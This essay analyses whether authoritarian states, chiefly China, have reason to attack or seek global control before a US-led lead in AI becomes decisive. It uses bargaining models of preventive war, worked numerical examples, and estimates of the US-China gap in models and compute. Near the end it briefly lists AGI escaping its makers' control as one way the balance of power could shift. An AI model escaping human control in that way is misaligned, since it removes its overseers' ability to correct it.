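# Whether authoritarian states have reason to seek global control before a democratic technological lead becomes decisive

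## The argument and its premises

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Political scientists have studied such wars for decades as one way that shifts of power between states lead to violence. In recent years, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied the same reasoning to the possibility that the United States and its allies might build AI so far ahead of anyone else's that they could dictate terms to every other government. An authoritarian government that saw this coming, above all China's, might decide to act while it still could. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that such a government would seek control of the whole world because its rivals would otherwise gain it.

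The argument runs as follows:

1. A democratic bloc leads in a technology of great military and economic importance, and its lead is growing.
2. Past some point, the lead will let the bloc dictate terms to every other state.
3. The authoritarian state expects that it would then lose its regime or its independence.
4. It cannot trust any promise by the leading bloc to leave it alone.
5. Acting now offers it better prospects than waiting.

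Therefore the authoritarian state moves early.

Premises 1 to 4 give a government reasons to fear waiting, but they do not show that acting would turn out better, so premise 5 needs separate support. A government can face a bad future without having a good way to escape it, and a failed attack might end the regime or the country's independence sooner than waiting would have.

The technology is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, or the superintelligence that might follow it, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence if there is an intelligence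 explosion, in which AI does AI research and its abilities grow rapidly as a result. This matters for premise 1 because the leading side's advantage could then grow. Rivals ordinarily copy a new technology and the first mover's lead shrinks, but in an intelligence explosion the side with the better AI would also have better AI doing its research.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the resulting view the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. On this view, automated research turns a small lead into one that no competitor can close. The leader's AI designs new weapons and defences and runs the factories that make them. The leader can then disarm its opponents with little loss to itself, or threaten to, and shut down every other AI programme. The doctrine assumes that the builders of superintelligence will keep control of it, which many experts doubt.

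The position that premise 2 describes is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This is a capacity, which a state could have and never use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals, uses a version that adds duration, in which the holder can get its way by every lever of power and can keep that position indefinitely.

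The main obstacle to a decisive advantage is the second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. A state that keeps a reliable second strike can make conquest ruinous for any attacker, however good the attacker's software. Patell and Guest think it is unclear whether AI could ever give a state a decisive advantage, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear.

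Premise 3 is about expectations, which could fall well short of certainty. Patell and Guest define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival, and they list three things that a rival might doubt: that such an advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would want to use it for trampling. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a leadership gives even odds to the first, to the second if the first is true, and to the third if both are. It then puts the chance of trampling at one in eight. That may still be an intolerable risk to a government's survival, but waiting is much easier to justify than it would be if ruin were certain.

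Premise 4 is an instance of what theorists of war call a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot make a binding promise now not to exploit its greater power later. Without this premise, the two sides could agree on terms that both preferred to a fight. Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI would make the problem worse than usual. First, American conduct under today's constraints is weak evidence of how the United States would act once they are gone. Second, even a sincere promise may not last, because officials leave office and power may alter the aims of those who stay. A government with aggressive plans could also feign restraint until it had the advantage.

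The last premise describes a closing window, a period in which a state can still act with some prospect of success before a shift in power takes that prospect away. War in such a period is preventive, whereas a preemptive war is one a state begins because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), by the political scientist Jack Levy, drew this distinction and proposed that the strength of the preventive motive depends, among other things, on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up, and how likely they think a later war is. A slow decline into mild inferiority, with little prospect of war at the end, gives hardly any reason to fight. An intelligence explosion would make the expected decline very fast and very large. A power shift that once took decades might take months, and leaders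 would then have to decide on preventive war almost as quickly as they would on preemptive war.

### Denial, catching up and control

"Moving early" can have different aims. A state may seek denial, which means stopping or delaying its rival's advance without gaining dominance itself, for instance by sabotaging the rival's data centres. It may try to catch up by building or stealing the same technology. It may also seek global control, meaning lasting power over all other states, which goes well beyond regional dominance or security at home. Writers on AI rivalry tend not to distinguish these aims, but the five premises do not support them equally.

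The premises most easily support denial. If the danger is that a rival's lead will become decisive, a state can remove that danger for the time being by halting the rival's advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reason this way in *Against racing to AGI*. They doubt that racing would produce a decisive advantage as readily as its advocates suppose, but they expect that states which saw one coming would consider sabotage and physical attack to escape subservience.

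Trying to catch up also has direct support, since it would narrow the lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which racing is rational even when AGI is likely to end in ruin. In the model, the second mover suffers the catastrophe whatever it does, so waiting doesn't protect it. Each side therefore races, because a slim chance of controlling AGI is better than none. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the second mover can't lower the risk by holding back.

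To support seeking global control, the argument needs a sixth premise, that nothing short of control would make the regime safe. A government might come to believe this because the effects of denial are temporary. The leading side can rebuild its data centres, its scientists keep their knowledge, and it now has proof that the other state is an enemy. Parity might not be safe either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) did much to spread the idea of an AI race with China, compares AI with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, and no crash programme by the other could overturn the balance. If a few months' lead in AGI were decisive, a secret crash programme could overturn it, and a state that had just drawn level could not safely stop there.

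Still, the sixth premise is demanding. It holds only if denial cannot last and parity cannot protect the regime, and a regime with a secure second-strike capability has some protection without controlling anyone else. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, preventive war rests on the simple assumption that more relative power always brings more security. That assumption is very doubtful for a bid for global control, which gives every other state a reason to combine against the bidder. Control is also much harder to achieve than denial, since a government that moves early because it cannot keep up with one bloc would have to overpower that bloc and everyone else.

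From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a state is trying to catch up or to gain global control. If the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, then a state that races only to avoid domination, and wins, will have the means to dominate others. A Chinese crash programme would therefore be weak evidence of a plan to rule the world, because a frightened government and an ambitious one would both start one.

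### Who has stated the argument

Aschenbrenner comes closest to stating the full argument. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Situational Awareness, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 coalition deaths. He thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors.

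Aschenbrenner writes that the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least at first. He explains in a footnote that each side will want to disable the enemy's superintelligence clusters before someone gains an irreversible lead. Such strikes would aim to stop a rival from getting ahead rather than to gain global control, and he attributes the incentive to everyone in the race, including democracies. He also expects China to try to catch up by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He describes world conquest as something dictators could do with superintelligence, but not as something that fear of an American lead would drive them to attempt.

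His remedy is to offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. They would get noninterference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, and the United States would avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. The timing is awkward because the offer would arrive when the rival had the least time left to act, and it would come from a country that would soon need nobody's consent. Premise 4 is strongest under those conditions.

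Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to give up competing than to "fight a superior foe". Amodei hopes the result could be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand.

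The essay does not discuss what those adversaries might do before the coalition had its advantage, but it does give them grounds for premise 3. Amodei thinks AI might favour democracy everywhere once democracies control the strongest systems, because democracies could then open channels of information that autocracies could not block. He imagines every citizen carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. A reader in Beijing would see this as a peaceful route to the end of one-party rule.

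Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) states the first two premises more fully. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so the leader may gain a "runaway advantage". Amodei wants to deny China chips during the few years he thinks are critical, and wants democracies to be strong enough to contain autocracies and to disrupt them from within. He also mentions a stronger position that one could take, that autocracy is not an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. He addresses early moves only in a footnote, which warns that disagreement about whether nuclear deterrence still works might destabilise relations between nuclear powers. Amodei worries about an autocracy that gets ahead. But he argues that the stakes are too high for democracies to rely on their nuclear deterrent against a rival with better AI, and an autocracy that had fallen behind could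 make the same argument.

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the entente strategy soon after the first essay appeared. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he argues that a Western rush to build AGI "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so both sides lose if either finishes. He wants each country to develop controllable "tool AI" under national safety standards and hold back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe.

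So Tegmark predicts that the trailing side will try to catch up, not that it will attack or seek global control. If he is right that nobody could control AGI, premise 2 fails, since no bloc would hold the advantage it describes. The case for denial would survive, though, because an uncontrolled superintelligence built in California would be as dangerous to China as to the United States. The case for stopping together would also be stronger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choices of rival superpowers and finds that a moratorium on superintelligence is not necessarily against a state's interest. Premise 5 leaves out this option because it compares only acting with waiting.

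### What an assessor has to find out

The words "democratic" and "authoritarian" simplify a good deal. One reply to Amodei, *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, objects that "authoritarian" describes how a country governs itself, when what matters is whether it is aggressive abroad. This is a fair objection to assuming that every autocracy wants to conquer other countries. But the five premises require only a frightened government, and a democracy that had fallen behind could reason the same way. Autocracies differ in that their rulers may fear for their regime even when their country's independence is safe.

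The autocracies also differ from one another. Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI and notes that most other countries with less democratic governments have no companies building frontier models. Russia, which is one of those countries, has a large nuclear arsenal but much less hope than China of competing in AI, so denial and reliance on its second strike are more realistic choices for it than catching up. It might also have little to gain from a Chinese victory. On the democratic side, the leading systems are built by private companies that are not arms of the state, though rivals may see them that way. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, the maker of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

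It also matters whether "having reason to act" refers to the facts or to what a government believes. A leadership could attack because of a lead that was never going to be decisive, or sit still in front of one that was. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely for now whatever the real danger. An assessor therefore has to keep the two apart, and can take the questions in this order:

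1. How bad, and how likely, must the consequences of waiting be before early action becomes the better choice?
2. Would the lead in fact be decisive, even against a second strike, and how long would it last?
3. Does the authoritarian leadership believe that it would be, and that the leading side would use it to end the regime or the country's independence?
4. Which early moves are open to that leadership, how likely is each to work, and does it serve denial, catching up or global control?
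5. Have states in comparable positions moved early, and how did they fare?
6. What can the leading side do to make waiting safer for its rival?

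## Calculating the incentive to act now

A state that expects to fall behind has to compare what it could get by fighting now with the best peace its rival could credibly offer if the state waited. Political scientists use a simple model for this comparison, and its results often give less reason to fight than talk of a closing window of opportunity would suggest. The numbers below only illustrate the model and are not estimates of any real country's chances of winning or losses from war.

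### Why states usually do better to bargain

War is expensive for the winner as well as the loser, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) illustrates this with two players who have to divide $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less the $20), and both are better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30. If they avoid war, they can share the $40 they would have spent on it.

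The same holds for two states, A and B, disputing a prize worth 1. Let p be A's chance of winning a war, and let cA and cB be the costs of war to each side as shares of the prize. War is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to war if it gives A more than p − cA and less than p + cB. This bargaining range exists however likely one side is to win. Slantchev (2014) points out in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that even a state certain to lose can get something, because the winner would rather concede a little than fight.

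Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states fight. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. If both players in the dollar example are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. They cannot resolve this by talking, because each gains by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans. The second is the commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break a deal that both prefer to war. The argument about closing windows rests mainly on this second explanation.

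Even if only one side can hold a decisive strategic advantage, there could still be a bargain that both sides prefer to war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) makes this argument about indivisible prizes in general. If A would win the prize by war three times in ten, the two sides could draw lots at the same odds and avoid the destruction of war. The obstacle is again a commitment problem, because the loser of the draw might refuse to give up the prize and nobody could make it do so.

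### The commitment problem in two periods

Suppose that A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide today and another worth 1 to divide tomorrow. A is the declining state. It would win a war with chance pH today but only with the lower chance pL tomorrow, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. Slantchev works out A's choice in this way:

1. If A fights today, it wins both prizes with chance pH and pays cA once. War is worth 2pH − cA.
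2. If A keeps the peace, the most that B can give it today is the whole prize, which is worth 1.
3. Tomorrow B will concede at most pL + cB, because it would rather fight than give up more. A has no reason to believe a larger promise.
4. The best credible peace is therefore worth 1 + pL + cB.

A fights if war is worth more than this peace. Rearranging the terms gives the condition:

pH − pL > (1 − pH) + cA + cB

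The left side is the size of the power shift, and the right side is A's chance of losing today plus the costs of war to both sides. B's costs count because B would make concessions to avoid them, and A can get those concessions by staying at peace.

With pH at 0.8, pL at 0.3 and costs of 0.1 each, the power shift is 0.5, which exceeds the right side of 0.4, so A fights. If the costs rise to 0.2 each, the right side becomes 0.6 and A waits.

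If A starts as the weaker side, with pH at 0.4, and expects to have no chance of winning tomorrow, the shift is 0.4. The right side is at least 0.6 even if war costs nothing, so A waits. War would bring A 0.8 on average, and B can offer more than that by handing over today's prize, which is worth 1. In the two-period model, a state with even odds or worse never fights, however far it expects those odds to fall.

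Treating decline as a sufficient reason for war is a common error. Fearon objects that arguments for preventive war typically don't consider whether the two states could strike a bargain. The rising state doesn't want to fight while it is weak, so it has a strong incentive to make concessions. An argument that China must strike because it is about to fall behind permanently makes the same mistake if it ignores what the United States could offer and the damage a war would do.

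When A fights in this model, it does so to avoid the peace it would have to accept once B was stronger, not because it expects B to attack it later. Fearon gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Nobody thought that Iraq would invade the United States, but control of so much oil would have given it great bargaining power. Levy counted the likelihood of a later war among the factors that strengthen the preventive motive. It plays no part in Fearon's model, because the declining state gives way and the later war never happens. If Beijing fears having to accept American terms, an American assurance that it would never attack China would therefore not address that fear.

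Good faith doesn't solve the problem either. In the model, each side fully understands the other's motives, and B wants to bind itself. Slantchev notes that A would have no reason to fight if B could commit to bargaining tomorrow as though power had not shifted. But B will have no incentive to keep such a promise when the time comes. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could also ignore the loss of trade and allies that usually follows a broken treaty, so the problem is worst in the case that worries writers on AI.

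A has a commitment problem too. Fearon observes that if the declining state could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to fight now. A nuclear-armed state might try to make that commitment by automating retaliation, though this would be dangerous.

### A longer future

The two-period model understates what A has to lose, because the present makes up half of all the time there is. A government that fears permanent subjection is thinking about a much longer future. To allow for this, let the periods go on without end and let d, the discount factor, be the weight that A gives to each period relative to the one before. If d is 0.9, a prize in the next period is worth nine-tenths of the same prize now. Let cA and cB now stand for losses that continue in every period after a war. Averaged over the whole future, A fights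 if:

pH − cA > (1 − d) + d(pL + cB)

The left side is the value of war. On the right, A receives the whole prize in the present period, weighted by 1 − d, and its reduced share in all later periods, which together are weighted by d.

Here a weak state may fight. Suppose that d is 0.9, pH is 0.3, pL is 0.02 and each side's costs are 0.05. War is worth 0.25 to A and the best peace is worth 0.163. A will probably lose the war, but it still does better by fighting, because one period of generous concessions can't make up for its weaker position in later periods. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers at a time.

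| Illustrative case | Value of war to A | Value of the best peace | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.25 | 0.163 | Fight |
| Very fast shift, or a very patient A (d = 0.99) | 0.25 | 0.079 | Fight |
| Slow shift, or an impatient A (d = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.535 | Wait |
| War ruinous for A, as a nuclear war would be (cA = 0.5) | −0.20 | 0.163 | Wait |
| A can still do B great harm later (cB = 0.3) | 0.25 | 0.388 | Wait |
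| A expects to catch up part of the way (pL = 0.12) | 0.25 | 0.253 | Wait |

A period lasts as long as the power shift takes. If the shift takes decades, B has decades to compensate A, and d is low. If it takes months, as it might in an intelligence explosion, B has hardly any time to compensate A, and d is close to 1. Roughly, A then fights if the power shift, pH − pL, is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

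The incentive to attack depends heavily on how the losses from war are counted. In Fearon's long-horizon version, a state suffers them once, so they matter little to a patient state weighing them against an endless future. Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction of the prize, which better describes a war between great powers. On that assumption, if war destroys a tenth of the prize, a very patient state gains from attacking only if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than 0.11. If war destroys a fifth, the fall must exceed 0.25. If it destroys half or more, no fall is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot fall by more than 1. This last case would apply to a leadership that expected its attack to end in a nuclear exchange.

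Nuclear weapons also affect the value of waiting, through cB. A's later share is pL + cB, so a state with no hope of victory can still hold out for good terms if it can do B serious harm while losing. The formula uses one value of cB throughout, but A's later share depends on the harm A could do to B *after* the shift. If American AI let the United States win every conventional battle but left some Chinese missiles able to reach American cities, pL might be close to zero while cB remained high, and waiting would be tolerable. The next section discusses whether AI could remove the protection those missiles provide.

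The right side of the formula is the value of peace to A if B concedes as much as it credibly can, starting with the whole of the present prize. No government is likely to offer that much. Suppose that A's cost of war is 0.2 and the other numbers are those of the starting case. War is worth 0.10 to A and the best peace is worth 0.163, so A should prefer that peace. But if B offers only 0.3 of the present prize and nothing afterwards, peace is worth just 0.03 and A fights, even though B could have kept to a deal that A would have accepted. So no credible offer can prevent war if war is worth more to A than the best peace, but even if the best peace is worth more, B still has to make a good enough offer.

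### Doubt about the lead

So far A has known exactly how far it will fall. In practice it has to guess whether the rival's lead will be decisive. Let q be the probability that A gives to this. If the lead is decisive, A's later chance of winning is zero. If it isn't, A stays where it was, with a chance of 0.3. Keep cB at 0.05 and suppose that A must choose before it finds out. The value of peace becomes:

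(1 − d) + d[(1 − q) × 0.3 + 0.05]

When d is 0.9 and the authoritarian state A's cost of war, cA, is 0.1, war is worth 0.2 to A. A then fights only if q, the probability it assigns to the democratic lead becoming decisive, is at least about 0.8. If cA rises to 0.16, A doesn't fight even when it is certain that the lead will be decisive. The threshold for q is lower when power shifts faster.

| Cost of war to A (cA) | Belief needed to fight, d = 0.9 | Belief needed to fight, d = 0.99 |
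|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.16 | Never fights | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | Never fights | Never fights |

A leadership that put the chance of ruin at one in eight, as in the previous section's example, would not fight in any of these cases, even if the fighting itself did it no harm. A one-in-eight chance of losing everything is a terrible risk, but fighting at odds of 0.3 is a far greater one.

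The comparison is even clearer for a regime that cares only about its own survival. In the model, a weak state gets little from peace because its share depends on what it could win by force, but a government that only wants to stay in power might value an ordinary peace much more. If losing a war would end the regime, an attack with a 0.3 chance of success has a 0.7 chance of ending it. The risk from waiting is at most q, and it is lower if the leading side might spare the regime. Such a government should wait unless it puts the chance that the lead will both prove decisive and remove it from power above 70 per cent. The threshold is lower for an ambitious government, which also counts what it could gain by winning.

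Slantchev makes the general point that doubt about the size of a power shift can favour peace, because a state that might suffer only a mild decline may prefer risking that decline to fighting. Doubt about who would win a war today has the opposite effect if both sides are optimistic, since each may fight because it expects to win. This differs from the preventive motive, which comes from a state's pessimism about its future position.

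Better information can therefore make war more likely. If A learns that the lead will be decisive, q rises, and so does A's incentive to attack. Powell criticises theories in which states fight only because they are uncertain about each other, since some wars begin when a state becomes confident that it faces a rival it cannot coexist with. But a state has good reason to wait for more evidence if it expects that evidence to arrive while an attack could still succeed.

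### Fast shifts, slow shifts and secret ones

Powell showed that fighting has the same cause in earlier models of preventive war, civil war and coups. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together gain by not fighting. The side that is weak for now needs to promise its opponent a large share of future benefits, but it will be strong enough to break the promise before fulfilling it.

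His analysis also covers the advantage of striking first. A state that decides to negotiate gives its enemy the chance to attack, which works like a sudden shift of power. Suppose that striking first raises a side's chance of winning by 0.1, being struck first lowers it by 0.1, and war destroys a tenth of the prize. If both states care enough about the future, at least one will do better by attacking, however they divide the prize. Aschenbrenner's worry about strikes on AI clusters is partly about this advantage. If data centres are easy to destroy and hard to protect, a government may attack early even if it doesn't expect to decline.

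A slow shift in power can also cause war if it goes on for long enough, as Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017). Powell's result might suggest otherwise, and Slantchev gives the usual reasoning, which is that if power shifts in many small steps, the two states can adjust their bargain after each one.

Suppose that in the starting case A's chance of winning falls from 0.3 to 0.02 in ten equal steps, with d at 0.99 for each step. Each step is 0.028, well below the bargaining surplus of 0.1, but A should still fight at the start. War is worth 0.25 to A, while peace is worth only about 0.16 even if B hands over the entire prize during all ten steps, because A gets only 0.07 per period afterwards. If A looked only one step ahead, it would wait, because peace would seem to be worth 0.329. That figure assumes that B will keep giving A a share of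 about 0.32 after the first step, which B will not do. If the same decline took thirty steps, peace would be worth about 0.31 and A would wait.

For AI, this means the abruptness of a breakthrough may matter less than people think. A lead that grew month by month for a year or so could give a trailing state nearly the same incentive to act now as one that appeared overnight. The incentive depends on whether the leading side has time to give the trailing side enough to make up for the long period after the lead is established.

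All these models treat the power shift as something that just happens. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, pointed out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power. If the rival can see the investment and credibly threaten to attack in response, the investor has reason not to go ahead, and peace prevails even though the shift would have been large enough to cause a war. In their model, preventive war occurs only when the rival is uncertain about what the other side is building.

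In the starting case, suppose that B keeps 0.7 of the prize if it builds nothing, can expect 0.65 if it builds openly and A attacks, and can take 0.93 if it builds in secret and finishes. B loses by building openly, but it can expect to gain by building in secret if its chance of escaping notice is better than about 18 per cent. A knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely their targets are to be building nothing. An effective threat deters most of the states that would have built something, but the attacker cannot tell which states those are.

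How well this fits AI is unclear. A rival can find large data centres by satellite, but it can't see which algorithms are running there or how capable an unreleased model is. Companies build most of this capacity for commercial reasons, and no government could easily stop them. To that extent the shift resembles ordinary economic growth, and visibility won't prevent it. The peaceful result also requires a credible threat of war. If a trailing state's attack would fail or bring ruinous retaliation, its threats won't deter anyone from building AI, and it would have to accept the shift even if it could see it clearly.

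### Denial, catching up and control in the same terms

In these models, the winner of a war takes the whole prize forever, so the war resembles a bid for control more than an act of sabotage. But A faces only one opponent, whereas a state seeking global control would have to overcome many. If that halved A's chance of winning in the starting case, from 0.3 to 0.15, war would be worth 0.10 and the best peace 0.163, so A would wait. The larger coalition would probably raise A's costs as well. The same leadership could therefore have reason to fight one rival but not to seek global control.

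Denial brings smaller gains but may involve much smaller losses. Suppose A receives 0.3 of the prize per period before the shift and 0.07 after it, and an attack has an even chance of postponing the shift by five periods. With d at 0.9, the attack is worth about 0.42 of one period's prize. A covert operation would be worthwhile if A's losses from it were below this amount. A war that reduced A's share by 0.05 in every later period would not be, because the discounted losses would total 0.45. The case for denial therefore depends heavily on whether the other side responds with war.

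Limited fighting can also make a settlement possible. In one model that Slantchev summarises, each battle slows the rising side's gain in strength. The declining side fights while power is shifting too fast to accept and stops once the remaining shift is small enough to bargain over. A campaign against data centres could follow this pattern, with each attack allowing more time for talks. But if the rising side can rebuild quickly and has learned to hide its work, an attack may leave the shift just as fast and harder to see.

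Catching up raises pL, A's later chance of winning. In the starting case, A no longer has reason to fight if its own investment raises pL from 0.02 to 0.12. For a trailing state, a race is therefore partly a substitute for war, and a policy that closes off the race makes war more attractive. Fearon adds that the rising state may want to hand over or limit some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack, if that can be done reliably. A transfer works better than a promise because the declining state already has what it needs when power shifts. Computing capacity could be transferred for this purpose, although whether the United States should ever give any to a rival is a policy question for later.

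The basic formula leaves out some reasons to fight or wait, including the cost of deterrence. Powell shows that a state may prefer war if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war". Suppose A's cost of war is 0.15 and the rest of the starting case is unchanged. War is worth 0.15 to A and the best peace is worth 0.163, so A waits. If A must also spend 0.02 of the prize on defence in every later period, peace is worth only 0.145, and A fights.

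A ruler's gains and losses from war may also differ from the country's. Powell describes a ruling faction that would gain from a war even though the nation would lose by it, because fighting and winning would make the faction more likely to stay in office. This incentive is stronger when victory is likely, when the expected losses from war are small and when holding office brings a much larger share of the country's wealth. But if a failed attack would bring down the ruler while the country survived, the ruler has more to lose than the nation does. For an autocracy, cA and pH should therefore describe the war as the leadership would experience it.

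Even with all these numbers, nobody could predict with certainty whether a particular state would fight. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The formulas can rule out a preventive war as irrational, for instance when its costs exceed any possible power shift. Where they favour war, they identify a motive, but governments have often had a motive for war without starting one.

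## Judging whether the lead would be decisive

Much of the last section's arithmetic depended on q, the probability a trailing state assigns to its rival's lead becoming decisive. That probability should depend on how large the lead is and what a lead of that size would allow the leading side to do. The size of the lead is easier to measure than what it would allow, though published figures range from about two months to about ten.

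### How large the lead is

Most comparisons look at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the lag between them is a rough measure of the gap between the countries. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and an Anthropic model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it rose by 29 because a lag measured this way grows daily until a better open model comes out.

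The research group Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its index, which combines many benchmarks. The lag in cybersecurity is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open model for cybersecurity, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, a lag of about five months when measured to the release of Kimi's weights.

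Estimates of the gap depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The writer Dan Wang puts the American laboratories six to nine months ahead in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency.

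These comparisons cover only public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones. If a company withholds its best model for three months, a comparison of released models understates its lead by three months. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would partly offset this understatement.

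America's lead in compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI, is much larger. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), gives the American share for the first half of 2026 as 78 per cent. China has about 18 per cent of the chips, but many of them are less powerful, so counting chips overstates its share of compute almost twofold.

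Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, and Wang puts it at about seven to one. To explain why this advantage produces a lead of only months, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that many companies share the chips on each side, so no single laboratory has close to its country's total. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart.

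The compute gap may also shrink. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares American compute with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Its projected ratios for 2030 range from 3:1 to 17:1, depending on American policy and how quickly China learns to make its own chips. In the projections with looser American controls, the ratio peaks at 7:1 in 2027 and then falls. A Chinese government that expected this would have some reason to wait, because its relative position would improve later in the decade.

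### What a month is worth

A three-month lead matters more when progress is fast, because the leader can achieve more in those three months. METR, an independent AI evaluator, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much longer the leader's tasks would be than the follower's at that pace and at two others chosen for comparison.

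| Time horizon doubles every | Leader three months ahead | Leader six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times as long | 1.8 times as long |
| 3.6 months (METR's estimate) | 1.8 times as long | 3.2 times as long |
| 1 month (a hypothetical intelligence explosion) | 8 times as long | 64 times as long |

The follower in the bottom row is no further behind in months than the one in the top row, but it faces a far more capable rival. A trailing state can therefore take only limited comfort from a steady lag.

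There is some evidence that progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Epoch AI's index also puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, above the trend of earlier models, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

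### From AGI to national power

A large lead in AI is still only a lead in AI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's study for a Washington think tank, sets out five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

1. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
2. It could give one country more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
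3. It could provide new military capabilities.
4. It could escape its makers' control or pursue aims they did not intend, on a large scale.
5. It could have political effects that follow from all of these.

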